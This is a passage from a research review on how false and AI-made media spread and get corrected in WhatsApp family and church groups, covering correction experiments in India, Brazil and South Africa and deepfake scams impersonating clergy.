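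Today's tools leave far fewer flaws. Weikmann and colleagues cite two studies in which high-quality deepfakes were as credible as authentic video. A good deepfake now probably has about the same advantage over text that Sundar's team found for ordinary video. It may have no advantage over a good cheapfake, which already looks real because most of its content is real.

### Believing it and passing it on

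The Indian results also show that people may be willing to share a message they do not believe. Only 33 percent of people who read the text version believed it, but 67 percent said they would share it, so at least a third were willing to share it without believing it. For video, the figure was at least 20 percent. Some may have wanted to warn others or ask whether it was true. However, some of the people Shahid and colleagues interviewed shared videos they knew to be fake because the videos suited their views.

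British users were much more reluctant to forward messages. On Vaccari and colleagues' scale from 0 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely"), their average willingness was 0.81, slightly below "probably not". The BBC label raised it by less than 0.1, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But the label made participants more inclined to stay silent and less inclined to ask the sender for more information. Attaching a name such as the BBC's to a false claim can therefore make people less likely to question it, even if nobody forwards it.

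It is less clear that closeness makes people forward messages more. Di Domenico and colleagues found no direct effect of tie strength on willingness to share their false story. Sterrett and colleagues found that a trusted sharer increased "engagement", but this measure included following the sharer, which people would naturally do more for someone they trust. In Argentina, participants who imagined a named contact as the sender were more likely to expect that forwarding the news would upset other people. The best hint of an effect is that people re-share corrections more when they come from family or a close friend than from an acquaintance, according to Harvard's Shorenstein Center.

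All these figures reflect what people said they would do in a survey, where they risked nothing by saying no. In a family, a nephew who ignores his uncle's video may be criticized for it.

### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have varied both how close the sender is and whether a false message is AI-made. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) comes nearest. Its participants imagined an email from "Alex", who was a friend, a colleague or a stranger, and received different information about whether Alex had used AI to write it. But the study measured what participants thought of Alex, not whether they believed a false claim. The type of message also varied with closeness, since the friend sent thanks and one of the strangers sent a cover letter. *Reconsidering Misinformation in WhatsApp Groups*, by Kuru, Campbell and colleagues, asked 3,664 users in three countries about trust within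 their groups, but surveys cannot fill the gap because they cannot assign people a sender at random.

Half of the answer may already be in public data. Vaccari and colleagues told each participant that the message came from a family member, a friend or an acquaintance, chosen at random. They report that the choice of sender did not alter their findings about the BBC label. They don't report whether people believed the message more when it came from a family member, but anyone can download the data and check.

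A full test could ask each participant to name a close relative and an acquaintance from their WhatsApp contacts, then show them a message as if one of those two had forwarded it. (Tsahi Hayat and a colleague did something similar with 217 people's real Facebook friends.) The same claim would appear as text, a cheapfake or a deepfake made with a current tool. Another group would see it in WhatsApp with no sender named, which avoids the problem with the Argentine control group. Some of the claims should be true, including some in AI-made videos, or participants could score well by rejecting anything that looked artificial. The researchers would ask about belief and forwarding separately, and would not control for the sender's trustworthiness in the main comparison.

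Studies could test whether a deepfake's flaws put people off when an acquaintance sends it but not when a sister does. That result would match what Di Domenico and colleagues found for a dubious source, and it would mean that trust amplifies AI-made deception in particular. Closeness could also make people more suspicious, since they may know their sister well enough to notice when she shares something she normally never would.

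Such an experiment would need to be large. If each participant rates one message, about 800 people are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a closeness effect of 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of the BBC effect. For the same chance of detecting a closeness effect that is 0.2 standard deviations larger for deepfakes than for cheapfakes, the experiment would need about 3,100 people across those two formats, because both effects have a margin of error. Most experiments on closeness so far have had fewer than 300 participants.

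## When do group members correct a false message, and when do they stay silent?

When a family group receives a false video, one member can keep the others from being deceived by replying that it is false. Researchers call this social correction. Nearly all the evidence on it concerns ordinary falsehoods, and only one of the studies below, from South Africa, followed AI-made content.

### Trust and correcting in three countries

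In late August 2019, Kuru and colleagues asked WhatsApp users in Singapore, Turkey and the United States to think of the group they used most. The users rated on five-point scales how much they trusted its members, how likely they were to see false information there, and how often they corrected people who shared false news.

The estimates below come from one statistical model of the answers. Each is how much the second item differs when the first is one point higher and the other factors are held constant.

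| Relationship | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Group of family or close friends (compared with other groups) and trust | +0.33 |
| Similar race and trust | +0.14 |
| Similar political views and trust | +0.13 |
| Larger group (per size band) and trust | −0.02 |
| Trust and perceived risk of misinformation | −0.24 |
| Trust and correcting others | +0.26 |
| Perceived risk and correcting others | +0.12 |

People who trusted their group more were less worried about false messages but corrected them more often. Their lower worry slightly reduced how often they corrected, because people who see less risk also correct less. This indirect effect is about −0.03 (−0.24 × 0.12), which leaves a total effect of trust on correcting of 0.23. Someone two points higher on trust would be almost half a point higher on correcting.

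The survey cannot show that trust causes members to correct one another, because Kuru and colleagues questioned everyone only once and could not see which came first. Members may correct one another because they trust one another, or they may come to trust a group, and see less risk in it, after watching its members catch mistakes. Outspoken, sociable people might also be more likely both to trust their groups and to correct others. When the researchers reversed the order in their model, it fitted the data poorly, but they still warn against reading the results as causal.

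The wording of the question also affects the results, because people can only report correcting messages they recognized as false. A woman who trusts her family completely and misses nine in ten fakes could truthfully answer that she "always" corrects the ones she notices.

Two nationally representative surveys in Brazil fit the more hopeful reading. Kalogeropoulos and Rossini (2025), in *Unraveling WhatsApp group dynamics to understand the threat of misinformation*, found that people in WhatsApp groups where they had no personal ties reported more exposure to misinformation and believed more of it. This is also a correlation, and people drawn to rumors may join more groups of strangers.

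### What a correction does to belief

In *“I Don’t Think That’s True, Bro!” Social Corrections of Misinformation in India*, Badrinathan and Chauchard (2024) tested whether corrections cause people to believe false claims less. They showed about 5,100 people online invented WhatsApp group conversations and chose at random who saw a correction. A correction from another user substantially lowered belief in false claims, including claims tied to participants' group identities. Partisan loyalty did not consistently weaken the effect, which surprised the researchers because it often does in Western studies.

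Citing a source made corrections more effective in only a minority of cases, and then only slightly. In a Twitter post reproduced in BOOM's *How to be a fact checking warrior on WhatsApp*, Badrinathan summarized an early version of the results by saying that "a random guy" with no source did about as well as credible fact-checkers.

Badrinathan also worked on a later experiment that found much weaker effects. In March 2021, Altay, Andı and colleagues showed 3,000 people in India, Brazil and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19 (*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, 2025). Under four of the six false posts, some participants saw a short comment from another user saying that the post was false. Others saw the same comment with a preview of a news organization's fact-check.

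| Country | Fall in belief, comment only | Fall in belief, comment and link | Fall in willingness to share, comment only | Fall in willingness to share, comment and link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.0 percent | 10.8 percent | 5.7 percent | 11.6 percent |
| Brazil | 5.7 percent | 6.9 percent | 11.2 percent | 7.4 percent |
| United Kingdom | 1.2 percent | 8.2 percent | 1.8 percent | 8.4 percent |

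Only the two Indian results with a link were statistically significant. The British participants hardly believed the false posts to begin with, so a correction had little belief to reduce. Overall, links did not make a significant difference, as in the earlier experiment.

The large difference between the two Indian results is hard to explain. The later study used comments on Facebook, where the person correcting would usually be a stranger, and its Indian posts were in English. A reply in a group chat may be more persuasive, but the chat in the earlier experiment was imaginary, so its participants did not know the person correcting either.

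### Who sends the correction, and in what form

In *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* (2022), Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues varied the relationship between the sender and the recipient of a correction. An earlier report on the project, *Understanding Misinformation on Mobile Instant Messengers (MIMs) in Developing Countries* (2020), describes the design. The researchers recruited about 5,700 mobile internet users in India, Pakistan and Nigeria and asked each to name a real person. Depending on their group, participants named a close friend or relative, or a casual acquaintance, who either shared or opposed their politics. They then read a false story that suited their own political side, followed by a correction they were to imagine this person had sent.

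Participants were more willing to pass on the correction if it came from someone close to them or someone who agreed with them politically, and the effect was largest when both were true. Closeness made a difference only among people who believed the correction. The causal evidence for closeness is also limited to the half of participants who passed the attention checks.

In India and Pakistan, corrections sent as voice messages interested people more than text or images and reduced belief in the false story more. Interviewees said they exchanged voice messages all day and could listen while doing other things. A spoken correction may also feel more personal. The researchers did not test formats in Nigeria, so the advantage of voice may be regional.

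*Social proximity and misinformation* (Armand, Augsburg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on shared religion among about 4,000 households in the slums of Lucknow and Kanpur, two cities in Uttar Pradesh with a history of Hindu–Muslim tension. Each household received two automated voice calls during the pandemic. A local citizen introduced the call, and then doctors corrected a common misconception, such as the idea that a vegetarian diet protects against COVID-19. A control group heard Bollywood gossip instead. The researchers randomly varied only the greeting in the introduction, which was either Hindu ("namaste") or Muslim ("salam alaikum").

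Interviewers later read out misconceptions, attributing each to a person with a Hindu- or Muslim-sounding name, and asked respondents whether they agreed. The doctors' message reduced agreement by 3.2 percent when the supposed speaker belonged to the other religion. When the supposed speaker shared the respondent's religion, the message reduced agreement only if it followed that religion's greeting. Agreement was then 4.6 percent lower than among respondents who heard the same doctors after the other religion's greeting.

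One plausible explanation is that people hesitate to contradict their own side until someone from that side introduces the correction. The effect is small and narrow. A matching greeting did not change what people knew about preventing infection or how closely they followed the advice, and the doctors' message did not reduce belief in ineffective precautions. People who heard the doctors also did less fact-checking themselves. The citizen on the recording was a stranger and nobody could forward the call, so the experiment tested shared identity, not friendship or kinship. Its corrections were medical, and corrections framed in religious terms might work differently.

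Kim (2025), in *Correcting Misinformation in Online Groups*, used observation and experiments in four South Korean studies of like-minded online groups. Kim found that members often corrected one another, that they favored their own group, and that corrections from fellow members reduced false beliefs. This suggests that people can agree politically and still correct each other. But online groups formed around a shared interest or opinion lack a family's hierarchy, and their members can leave more easily.

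### How often members correct one another

The experiments supplied the corrections, so they show what happens after somebody speaks up. In real groups, people usually stay silent. Garimella (2023), in *Community-Driven Fact-Checking on WhatsApp*, looked for corrections in nine months of messages, from 2019 and 2020, in 417 of the party-run Uttar Pradesh groups described earlier. He searched for the word "fake", including misspellings and translations, and annotators checked each result in context.

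Researchers found 84 genuine corrections, made by only 78 of the groups' 30,473 users, or about one in 390. None of the 78 had posted misinformation themselves. Group administrators made roughly a fifth of the corrections. Garimella estimates that members corrected about 11 percent of the misinformation in the groups.

Members mostly corrected falsehoods that did not suit the group. Among the false items that fitted a group's politics, Garimella found only three that anyone had challenged. In Pasquetto's experiment, people were most willing to pass on a correction when it came from a like-minded friend. This seems to suggest relying on such friends to correct false stories, but they are also the people least likely to object to them.

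Corrections also had to be quick. Some users posted half a dozen pictures or videos at once, and if nobody challenged a false one immediately, later messages buried it. About half of the corrections were polite requests, often addressed to a "brother". Many others were only a word or two long, and fewer than half a dozen in the whole study linked to a fact-checking site. People who were corrected did not change their habits, and 62 percent of them went on to post more misinformation.

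Garimella also found that correctors had stronger ties to the people they corrected than random pairs of users had to each other. This would support Kuru and colleagues, but he measured the strength of a tie by how often one user posted directly after another. Both correctors and posters of misinformation were unusually active, so they would often post directly after one another by chance.

A search for "fake" misses corrections made by private message, over dinner or with a sarcastic emoji, although Garimella's manual checks suggest that it missed few corrections within the chats. These groups were also political, and many of their members had only weak ties, so family groups could have a higher rate of correction. However, Garimella and colleagues found that corrections were also extremely rare in the donated chats from India, Indonesia and Colombia, which included some family groups.

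These figures can replace some of the illustrative values in the earlier model of spread. Suppose R, the average number of new groups reached from each group, is 1.5 without corrections. The largest cut in sharing that Altay and colleagues measured was 11.6 percent. If members corrected every false message before anyone else read it, R would fall to about 1.33, and the message would still spread. If they corrected only 11 percent of false messages that early, the average R would be 1.48. A relative's correction may well do more than a stranger's Facebook comment, but it would have to cut sharing by about three times as much to stop such a message, even if everyone saw it in time.

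### Reasons for silence

Respect for elders is one reason people don't correct messages they recognize as false. Malhotra and Pearce (2022), in *Facing Falsehoods*, interviewed 26 people aged 18 to 26 in Delhi about correcting older relatives on WhatsApp. Many brought up *izzat*, a person's honor and reputation, which also reflects on the family. One interviewee, Rahat, feared that if he corrected a distant relative, people would blame his parents for raising him badly. Another, Udita, asked her cousin to correct the cousin's parents instead of doing it herself.

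Many interviewees were blunt with their parents and grandparents. One told her mother directly that something she had shared was wrong. They took far more care with aunts, uncles and more distant relatives. Because a family group includes both, a young person who would correct her mother in private may say nothing when her mother's eldest brother posts the same video in front of thirty relatives.

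Interviewees had found indirect ways to correct false messages. Some told their parents that forwarded messages in general were unreliable, without mentioning the one in question. Others brought up the wider subject in conversation and mentioned the correct information. A lawyer called Simi preferred to post a link to a better source, which let her relatives know they were wrong without her saying so.

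A link may add little to the effect of a correction once someone has posted it, but Simi's habit suggests that having a link may enable a junior member of the family to post a correction at all, which the experiments could not detect. The more indirect methods reach fewer people. If a son tells his father over dinner to be careful with forwards, the twenty other people who saw the video don't learn that it was false.

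Malhotra and Pearce analyzed only occasions when people corrected someone, so their interviews show how people handle politeness but not how often it keeps them silent. The sample was also young, urban and partly drawn from one researcher's contacts. But fear of giving offense also occurs outside India. Chadwick's *New Study* reports on interviews that he, Hall and Vaccari held with 102 people in the United Kingdom, 33 of whom talked about rules their groups had made or might make to deal with misinformation.

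In small groups of family and friends, those interviewees took one another's trustworthiness for granted because of their history together. This made it emotionally harder to challenge a false message, since questioning the message could sound like questioning the person. In Kuru and colleagues' survey, by contrast, more trust went with more correcting. The two findings may involve different kinds of trust. Someone can trust her sister to be honest without trusting her to take a correction well, and the survey's questions about feeling accepted and cared for come closer to measuring the second kind.

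In larger groups of neighbors or workmates, people worried that they lacked evidence or would disturb the group's harmony. A rule such as "no unverified health news" can help in groups of either size, because a member who objects is enforcing an agreement instead of criticizing a friend. But in large groups, members sometimes came to see enforcing the rule as someone else's job and paid less attention themselves. The interviews do not show whether groups with rules pass on fewer falsehoods.

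The person left to correct a false message is often the administrator, who may be part of the problem. For *Hidden Virality and the Everyday Burden of Correcting WhatsApp Mis- and Disinformation*, Paris and Pasquetto interviewed and exchanged messages with 40 WhatsApp users in India. They found that members were reluctant to correct anyone when the administrator had much more social power than they did, especially women who were the targets of false or abusive messages. An administrator can remove a member at any time, so tools that support administrators will help only where the administrator wants accuracy.

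Some people see no point in speaking up. In the interviews that accompanied Pasquetto's experiment, one participant said that people who share fake news know what they are doing and that "I would simply look naive" for correcting them. Nearly everyone said they would check messages before forwarding them, but few could give a recent example of doing so. The researchers found only four people who routinely corrected others: two journalists, an academic librarian and a retired professor. All four handled sources for a living, and most families don't have anyone like that.

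### When the group rejects the correction

South Africa's 2024 election is one case in which people tried to correct AI-made content. *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Gondwe, 2025) analyzed 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups between February and June of that year. Three deepfakes of famous Americans were among the most widely shared fabrications. They showed Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the ruling African National Congress won, Donald Trump endorsing the new uMkhonto weSizwe party, and the rapper Eminem backing the Economic Freedom Fighters.

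Each video suited a particular audience, and sympathetic groups rarely questioned it. When someone posted a fact-check or a screenshot of a news report, members often dismissed it as propaganda or foreign interference. Some answered with sarcasm, emojis or mocking memes. The videos kept circulating after fact-checkers had identified them as false.

This seems to contradict Badrinathan and Chauchard, whose participants accepted corrections even on matters of group identity. The source of the correction may explain some of the difference. The South African groups were rejecting material from fact-checkers and news organizations, which they already regarded as hostile, while the Indian participants saw a reply from an apparent peer. Anyone who believed the Biden video would also see a denial from the American embassy as more foreign interference. Another difference is that participants in an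 experiment have no fellow partisans watching them for signs of disloyalty.

Gondwe's study is descriptive and does not report what percentage of corrections the groups rejected. Message records also can't show how many members quietly accepted a fact-check while others jeered. The study does not compare how groups received corrections of deepfakes and of cheapfakes, so the hostility may have had nothing to do with AI. Research assistants found the groups through public invitation links and their own networks, and chose them for their politics. A family that disagrees about politics might respond differently, because at least some of its members would welcome the correction.

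### Correcting a convincing AI fake

Every experiment above gave participants a correction that someone else had written. In a real group, a member first has to suspect the message, and a convincing AI fake may remove the reasons for suspicion. No study seems to have tested this, so what follows is inferred from the cues people used to spot older falsehoods.

In some of the corrections that Garimella collected, people explained how they knew the message was false. One person pointed out clumsy editing above the head of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. Another recognized that a picture came from near Dindigul, not Ambur, a different town in southern India.

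| What correctors relied on | Would it work against a convincing AI fake? |
|---|---|
| Visible signs of editing | Less and less, as the tools improve |
| Recognizing the real place or event | No, if the whole scene is artificial, though locals may notice that no such street exists |
| An earlier fact-check of the same item | Not until somebody has checked the new fake |
| Nothing about it on the television news | Yes for a national event, but not for a local or private one |

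Losing these cues would matter most where speaking up is already difficult. Suppose a niece gains *b* from correctly calling a video false and loses *k* if she says so and is wrong. She should speak only if her confidence that it is false is above *k* / (*b* + *k*). With her brother, *k* is about equal to *b*, so she needs to be more than 50 percent sure. With a senior uncle, *k* might be four times *b*, and she needs to be more than 80 percent sure.

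If a crude edit leaves her 90 percent sure that a message is false, she will correct either her brother or her uncle. If a good deepfake leaves her only 60 percent sure, she will still challenge her brother but not her uncle. These numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the embarrassment of correcting an uncle in public even when she is right, which would make her need to be surer still. She could also spend an hour looking for evidence, but the groups Garimella studied rarely returned to a message once the conversation had moved on.

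However, AI could make some corrections easier. Telling an uncle that he fell for a badly edited photograph implies that he is foolish, but a relative who says that AI videos fool everybody these days lets him keep his dignity. The young people in Delhi used links and general warnings for the same reason. As more people learn what the tools can do, "that's AI" may become a polite correction in family groups.

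It is also easy to call a true video fake. About a third of the messages containing "fake" in Garimella's search were not genuine corrections, and in many cases users had called something fake because they disagreed with it. If relatives begin to dismiss every unwelcome clip as AI, they will believe fewer deepfakes but also fewer real recordings, and they may not get any better at telling the two apart.

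## How do congregations spread, resist and suffer from fabricated media?

Members of a congregation can be as reluctant to contradict an elder as relatives are, and they also have a leader whose word can settle an argument. Few members of a church's WhatsApp group will argue with their pastor, whether she calls a video fake or forwards a fake one herself.

Most research on how congregations use messaging apps is about Christians, especially in Brazil, and about ordinary falsehoods rather than AI-generated ones. The evidence on AI-generated content comes mainly from the United States, where scammers have impersonated priests and pastors.

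### What sets a congregation apart

Members of a congregation meet regularly, so anyone who doubts a message from the pastor can ask about it on Sunday. Their chats also overlap. *As marcas das mídias sociais no voto das mulheres evangélicas* (Cunha, 2023) describes Brazilian evangelicals using WhatsApp groups for prayer, study, community work and pastoral advice, often with people from other churches. In the interviews it discusses, most of the 45 evangelical women said they got political news from family groups. A woman could therefore receive the same false story from her prayer circle and her sister when both got it from one person at church.

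Congregations are also used to giving, so a request for money that would seem odd from a colleague is normal from a pastor. WIRED's *AI Deepfakes Are Impersonating Pastors to Try to Scam Their Congregations* (2026) points out that clergy with large online followings often do ask for donations or sell things.

Cunha argues that social media has weakened the authority of pastors and bishops and turned gospel singers, YouTubers and podcasters into religious authorities. A pastor's correction may therefore have to compete with a video from someone her congregation watches every day.

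### The Rio de Janeiro study

The main study of Brazilian evangelicals and WhatsApp is a 2021 report by the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. Researchers collected 1,650 questionnaires in Baptist and Assembly of God congregations in Rio de Janeiro and Recife. They also held discussion groups and sent online forms to people of all religions and none. The study covers false content in general and predates today's AI tools.

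Almost 62 percent of the evangelicals surveyed said that political news was the most common false content. Evangelical Focus' *Brazil* (2022) reports that 29.7 percent admitted sharing something they knew was untrue. Only about 13 percent considered pastors and church leaders the most reliable source of information, while 33 percent said they turned to acquaintances more than to the media. Fellow members may therefore influence what people believe more than church leaders do.

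Accounts conflict on the study's best-known result. Evangelical Focus reports that 49 percent of evangelicals had received false news in evangelical groups. Cunha writes that 49 percent had received false content, and that 77.6 percent had received it in groups linked to their faith. Cunha's two figures can't be percentages of the same people, because everyone who received false content in a faith group also counts as having received false content. The 77.6 percent may be a share of the 49 percent, or the two figures may come from different questionnaires.

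The difference matters for comparisons with Catholics, 38.5 percent of whom reported receiving false messages in groups linked to their religion. Evangelicals have more opportunity to see falsehoods in religious WhatsApp groups because more of them belong to such groups (90.4 percent, against 71 percent of Catholics). Dividing by membership gives a fairer comparison.

| Reading of the evangelical figure | All evangelicals | Evangelicals in religious groups | Catholics in religious groups |
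|---|---|---|---|
| 77.6 percent of everyone | 78 percent | 86 percent | 54 percent |
| 49 percent of everyone | 49 percent | 54 percent | 54 percent |
| 77.6 percent of the 49 percent | 38 percent | 42 percent | 54 percent |

On Evangelical Focus's reading, the whole gap between evangelicals and Catholics disappears once group membership is taken into account. The researchers suggested that heavy use of religious groups might largely explain why evangelicals noticed more disinformation. The calculation assumes that the membership figures describe the same respondents. People could report only the falsehoods they recognized, so a group that is good at spotting them would seem more exposed to disinformation.

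### Religious content in Brazil's campaigns

Coletivo Bereia, a Brazilian project that fact-checks content from religious online spaces, published 103 election-related checks between January 2021 and October 2022. Cunha reports that only seven rated a claim true. The persecution of Christians was the most common theme, with 26 checks, and included the claim that Lula would close churches if he won. Another 19 checks dealt with Bolsonaro's supposed achievements. Researchers who monitored prayer and church WhatsApp groups in southeastern Brazil during the 2022 runoff found misleading messages that presented Bolsonaro as the nation's redeemer and Lula as demonic.

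The theme of persecution returned in October 2026, when Nikolas Ferreira, an evangelical congressman, shared a screenshot of a post in which Ana Elisa, a newly elected deputy from Lula's party, appeared to talk about closing churches. She denied writing it, and Projeto Comprova's *Deputada eleita nega post sobre fechar igrejas divulgado por Nikolas Ferreira* (2026) found no online record showing that it was authentic.

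Three days before the runoff, protesters in São Paulo drummed and sang at an event against the Bolsonaros. Ferreira, several pastors and a gospel news site shared a video of it, and posts claimed that followers of Afro-Brazilian religions were singing for Flávio Bolsonaro's death. Some called Christians to a "spiritual war". Thaila Vieira (2026) rated the claim false in *Abuso eleitoral nas mídias*, a fact-check for Bereia. David Dias, an Umbanda priest who helped organize the event, told her that the singers were Indigenous people performing a traditional song, with the words adapted to name their opponent. He said that tying an enemy up in a vine meant asking the forest to restrain him, not wishing him death or illness.

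Dias had a stake in the milder interpretation, but the case shows that a fabricator hardly needs AI for this kind of story. The footage was real, so an AI detector would not have flagged it. A member of an evangelical group could not have corrected the claim without knowing what the song meant. The people most at risk from the claim belonged to other congregations.

Other falsehoods came from, or concerned, religious figures:

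- A false story about Our Lady of Aparecida, Brazil's patron saint, put religion back at the center of the campaign in September, according to Amantéa (2026), in *Religião vira arma eleitoral entre Lula e Flávio*.
- Júnior Trovão, an Assembly of God pastor with 3.1 million Instagram followers who ran unsuccessfully for Congress, published at least three misleading posts during and after the runoff campaign (Luis Henrique Vieira (2026), in *Pastor assembleiano candidato derrotado nas eleições espalha mentiras*).

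All this circulated on open platforms, and nobody has counted how much of it reached church WhatsApp groups. AI did play a part in the wider campaign, but la diaria's *IA, religión y apuestas* (2026) lists deepfakes and religious content as separate tactics used to influence voters.

Clergy also campaigned in person. An analysis of more than 7,000 services found efforts to mobilize votes, mostly for candidates for deputy, according to Deutsche Welle's *Campanha eleitoral e discurso por voto consciente sobem ao púlpito nas igrejas* (2026). On October 13, More in Common Brasil and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro released a study of pre-election sermons. Christian politicians and lawyers then misrepresented its purpose as persecution, according to Menezes's *Deputados e juristas cristãos distorcem objetivo de estudo sobre política nas igrejas* (2026). Congregations that believe this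 claim may be less willing to let researchers see their chats.

### Do religious users share more falsehoods?

It is unknown whether religious people share more falsehoods than others with the same politics, age and group membership. A University of Brasília survey of 1,845 internet users found that people who shared false news about vaccines tended to be evangelical churchgoers, aged 35 to 44, poorer and less educated (Itabira Online). Any of these characteristics could explain the sharing.

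Amarante (2026), in *Polarização como regime moral no Brasil*, separates religion from politics. He surveyed 1,100 members of political WhatsApp groups in early 2025, half of them supporters of Lula and half supporters of Jair Bolsonaro. Evangelicals who supported Bolsonaro checked information less often than evangelicals who supported Lula, and were more likely to say they had shared false news.

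Amarante concludes that evangelical Bolsonaro supporters share more falsehoods than other religious groups. But his test of sharing compares evangelicals in different political camps, so it shows a difference between the camps. Isolating religion would require comparing evangelicals with Catholics in the same camp. His figures on trusted sources suggest that the religious difference might be small. Among Bolsonaro's supporters, 25 percent of evangelicals trusted WhatsApp as a source, compared with 28 percent of Catholics. The survey also did not control for age, education or income, and its participants were unusually political.

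Evidence from India suggests a link between religiosity and belief in falsehoods. For *Religious Messaging Against Covid-19 Misinformation*, Badrinathan and Chauchard asked 1,600 Hindus in November 2020 to judge 12 headlines about the pandemic. The least religious classified about nine correctly, compared with about four and a half for the most religious. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for demographics. However, they measured belief, not sharing, and could not fully separate the effect of religion from that of support for the BJP. Religious respondents also had more reason to believe many of the false headlines, which promoted traditional remedies tied to Hinduism.

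### Deepfakes of clergy

In November 2025, Father Mike Schmitz, a Catholic priest in Minnesota with more than 1.2 million YouTube subscribers, warned his audience about AI-generated videos of himself. In one, the fake Schmitz told viewers that a "demonic human" was watching them. In another, the fake Schmitz stood in front of an hourglass, said that places for sending prayers were running out and the next trip was four months away, and urged viewers to click a link to secure a blessing. In *Addressing the FAKE Videos of Me*, Schmitz (2025) adds that some clips asked for money for Lourdes, the Catholic pilgrimage site in France.

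*Fake Father Mike Accounts*, from Schmitz's publisher Ascension, tells followers that he will never start a chat on WhatsApp or Messenger, ask them to move to another platform, or request money or personal details by direct message. This advice suggests that scammers follow the video with private messages. Moving to a private chat would help a scammer because other followers could not see the conversation and post a warning, as they can under a public video.

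The Miami Herald's *Scamming the faithful* describes a scammer who impersonated Jennifer LeClaire, a pastor in Davie, Florida. The scammer sent a deepfake to a man named Sergio, who followed her morning prayers on Facebook. In it, LeClaire appeared to address him directly from what looked like her home. Sergio wrote to the real LeClaire, who had never heard of him, to demand the phone call and prophetic counseling he thought she had promised. The scammer, having gained his trust, had asked him for money.

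LeClaire told Sergio that she was not the person in the video, but she could not convince him. The fake LeClaire had said that "Satan is just trying to confuse you", which gave a believer a religious reason to dismiss any warning, including one from the real pastor. Other followers noticed poor grammar and too much blinking. LeClaire thinks Sergio may have missed these signs because English was not his first language.

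No reliable figure exists for losses in either case. Sergio stopped writing before LeClaire could find out how much he had paid, and the reports do not explain how he sent the money. For the Schmitz videos, nobody has published the number of victims or what happened to payments made through the link.

Scammers have also impersonated Father Rafael Capó, a Miami priest known for his bodybuilding videos, and asked his followers to support a ministry that did not exist. In August 2025, Bishop Robert Barron warned about deepfakes of himself, according to Zeale's *AI deepfakes are targeting elderly Catholics*.

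Some AI-generated videos show invented clergy, so no real bishop or pastor can deny having said the words. OSV News describes a video of a mock bishop confronting US immigration agents, which fooled many viewers. WIRED found a TikTok video with over 11 million views in which a nonexistent pastor denounces billionaires. Its caption presents it as filmed that morning in "my conservative grandma's church", so it resembles a clip that an ordinary churchgoer might share.

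### Followers and members

Sergio knew LeClaire's voice and kitchen-table manner, but she did not know he existed. Such one-sided acquaintance is common among online followers. It gives a scammer a trusted face to imitate and leaves the follower no ordinary way to check with the real person. A member of a congregation can phone the pastor, ask another member or wait until Sunday, but the hourglass in the Schmitz video discourages all three by making people hurry.

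Large followings are also more profitable for scammers. Suppose, for illustration, that one viewer in 10,000 sends $50. A video seen by an entire audience of 1.2 million would bring in $6,000, while the same video shown to a church of 200 would bring in an average of $1. This difference may help explain why most of the detailed cases involve religious celebrities.

A small church becomes worth targeting if the scammer can ask for a larger sum. An employee of ChurchTrac, which makes church management software, warned of calls in which a voice cloned from weekly livestreams asks someone at the church to transfer funds. This resembles scams that clone relatives' voices, except that the money belongs to an institution. The warning describes a possible scam, not a documented theft. But WIRED also reports that clergy in Alabama, New York and Florida have warned followers about impersonation through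 messages, calls and deepfakes, so celebrities are not the only targets.

Capó's experience shows that followers can also resist. Hundreds wrote to him about the fake profiles, and some young people asked whether a profile was really his. He says the scams decreased after platforms added extra verification to secure his real account.

### Older frauds

Scammers were posing as pastors long before deepfakes. In a common version, a scammer emails church members in the pastor's name, asks them to donate gift cards, and uses the card details to take the money. MinistryWatch's *How Scammers Use AI and Cryptocurrency to Defraud Churches* notes that AI can now copy a pastor's tone and grammar in these emails, removing some of the signs that used to reveal the scam.

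Affinity fraud exploits membership of a shared community, such as a church or an ethnic group, and is often committed by another member. MinistryWatch reports that Eligio Regalado, pastor of an online-only church, was indicted over an alleged $3.4 million scheme. He reportedly persuaded his congregation to invest in a worthless cryptocurrency and then stole most of the money. Another pastor, Francier Obando Pinillo, was indicted for allegedly drawing his Spanish-speaking congregation into a cryptocurrency marketing scheme.

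| Fraud | Who makes the request | Would asking the pastor expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gift-card email | An outsider posing as the pastor | Yes |
| Deepfake of the pastor | An outsider posing as the pastor | Yes, if the victim can reach the pastor and believes the answer |
| Affinity fraud by a pastor | The pastor | No, because the pastor would vouch for it |

Meeting in person therefore protects a congregation from impersonation but can make affinity fraud worse, since members have good reason to trust a pastor they know. The alleged Regalado scheme involved much more money than any documented loss from a deepfake of a pastor, though victims of impersonation may be too embarrassed to report it.

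### Corrections that quote scripture

Faith could also help people reject falsehoods. Badrinathan and Chauchard used their survey to test whether a correction works better with a religious message. They randomly assigned the 1,600 Hindu participants to read invented WhatsApp chats. In four versions, one user posted a false claim about COVID-19 and another corrected it. The correction was either plain or included verses from Hindu scripture about truth or not slandering others. Two versions with verses also named the chat as a Hindu or BJP group and had the corrector say that members should verify claims before posting. A control group read about an unrelated subject.

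Participants then judged six headlines about conspiracy theories and six about medical claims. The control group got 2.63 and 2.87 right on average. The table shows how many more the other groups got right.

| Correction | Conspiracy theories | Medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | +0.26 | +0.20 (not significant) |
| With scripture | +0.50 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| With scripture, in a Hindu group that checks claims | +0.33 | +0.34 |
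| With scripture, in a BJP group that checks claims | +0.47 | +0.33 |

Badrinathan and Chauchard present religious corrections as especially effective, but only one of the six comparisons with the plain correction was statistically significant. Scripture alone beat the plain correction by 0.24 headlines on conspiracy theories and made no difference on medical claims. With six comparisons, the chance of at least one looking significant by luck is roughly one in four. Scripture also worked no better among very religious participants, the group it should have suited best.

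The experiment tested corrections in which an ordinary group member quoted scripture, so it does not show what would happen if a priest made the correction. It used no AI-made content. It is one of the few relevant studies outside Christianity, along with the experiment in Lucknow and Kanpur on Hindu and Muslim greetings. There seems to be no equivalent of the Rio de Janeiro study for mosque or temple groups. The Rio results may not carry over to these groups, partly because many Hindu temples have worshippers but no formal membership.

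### Can clergy stop a false story?

There seems to be no documented case of clergy or a church group stopping a false story from spreading, though some are trying. In July 2026, ecumenical and civil society organizations in Brazil launched a campaign to mobilize religious communities against disinformation (Brasil de Fato, *'Boto Fé no Voto'*, 2026), but nobody has published a measurement of its effect.

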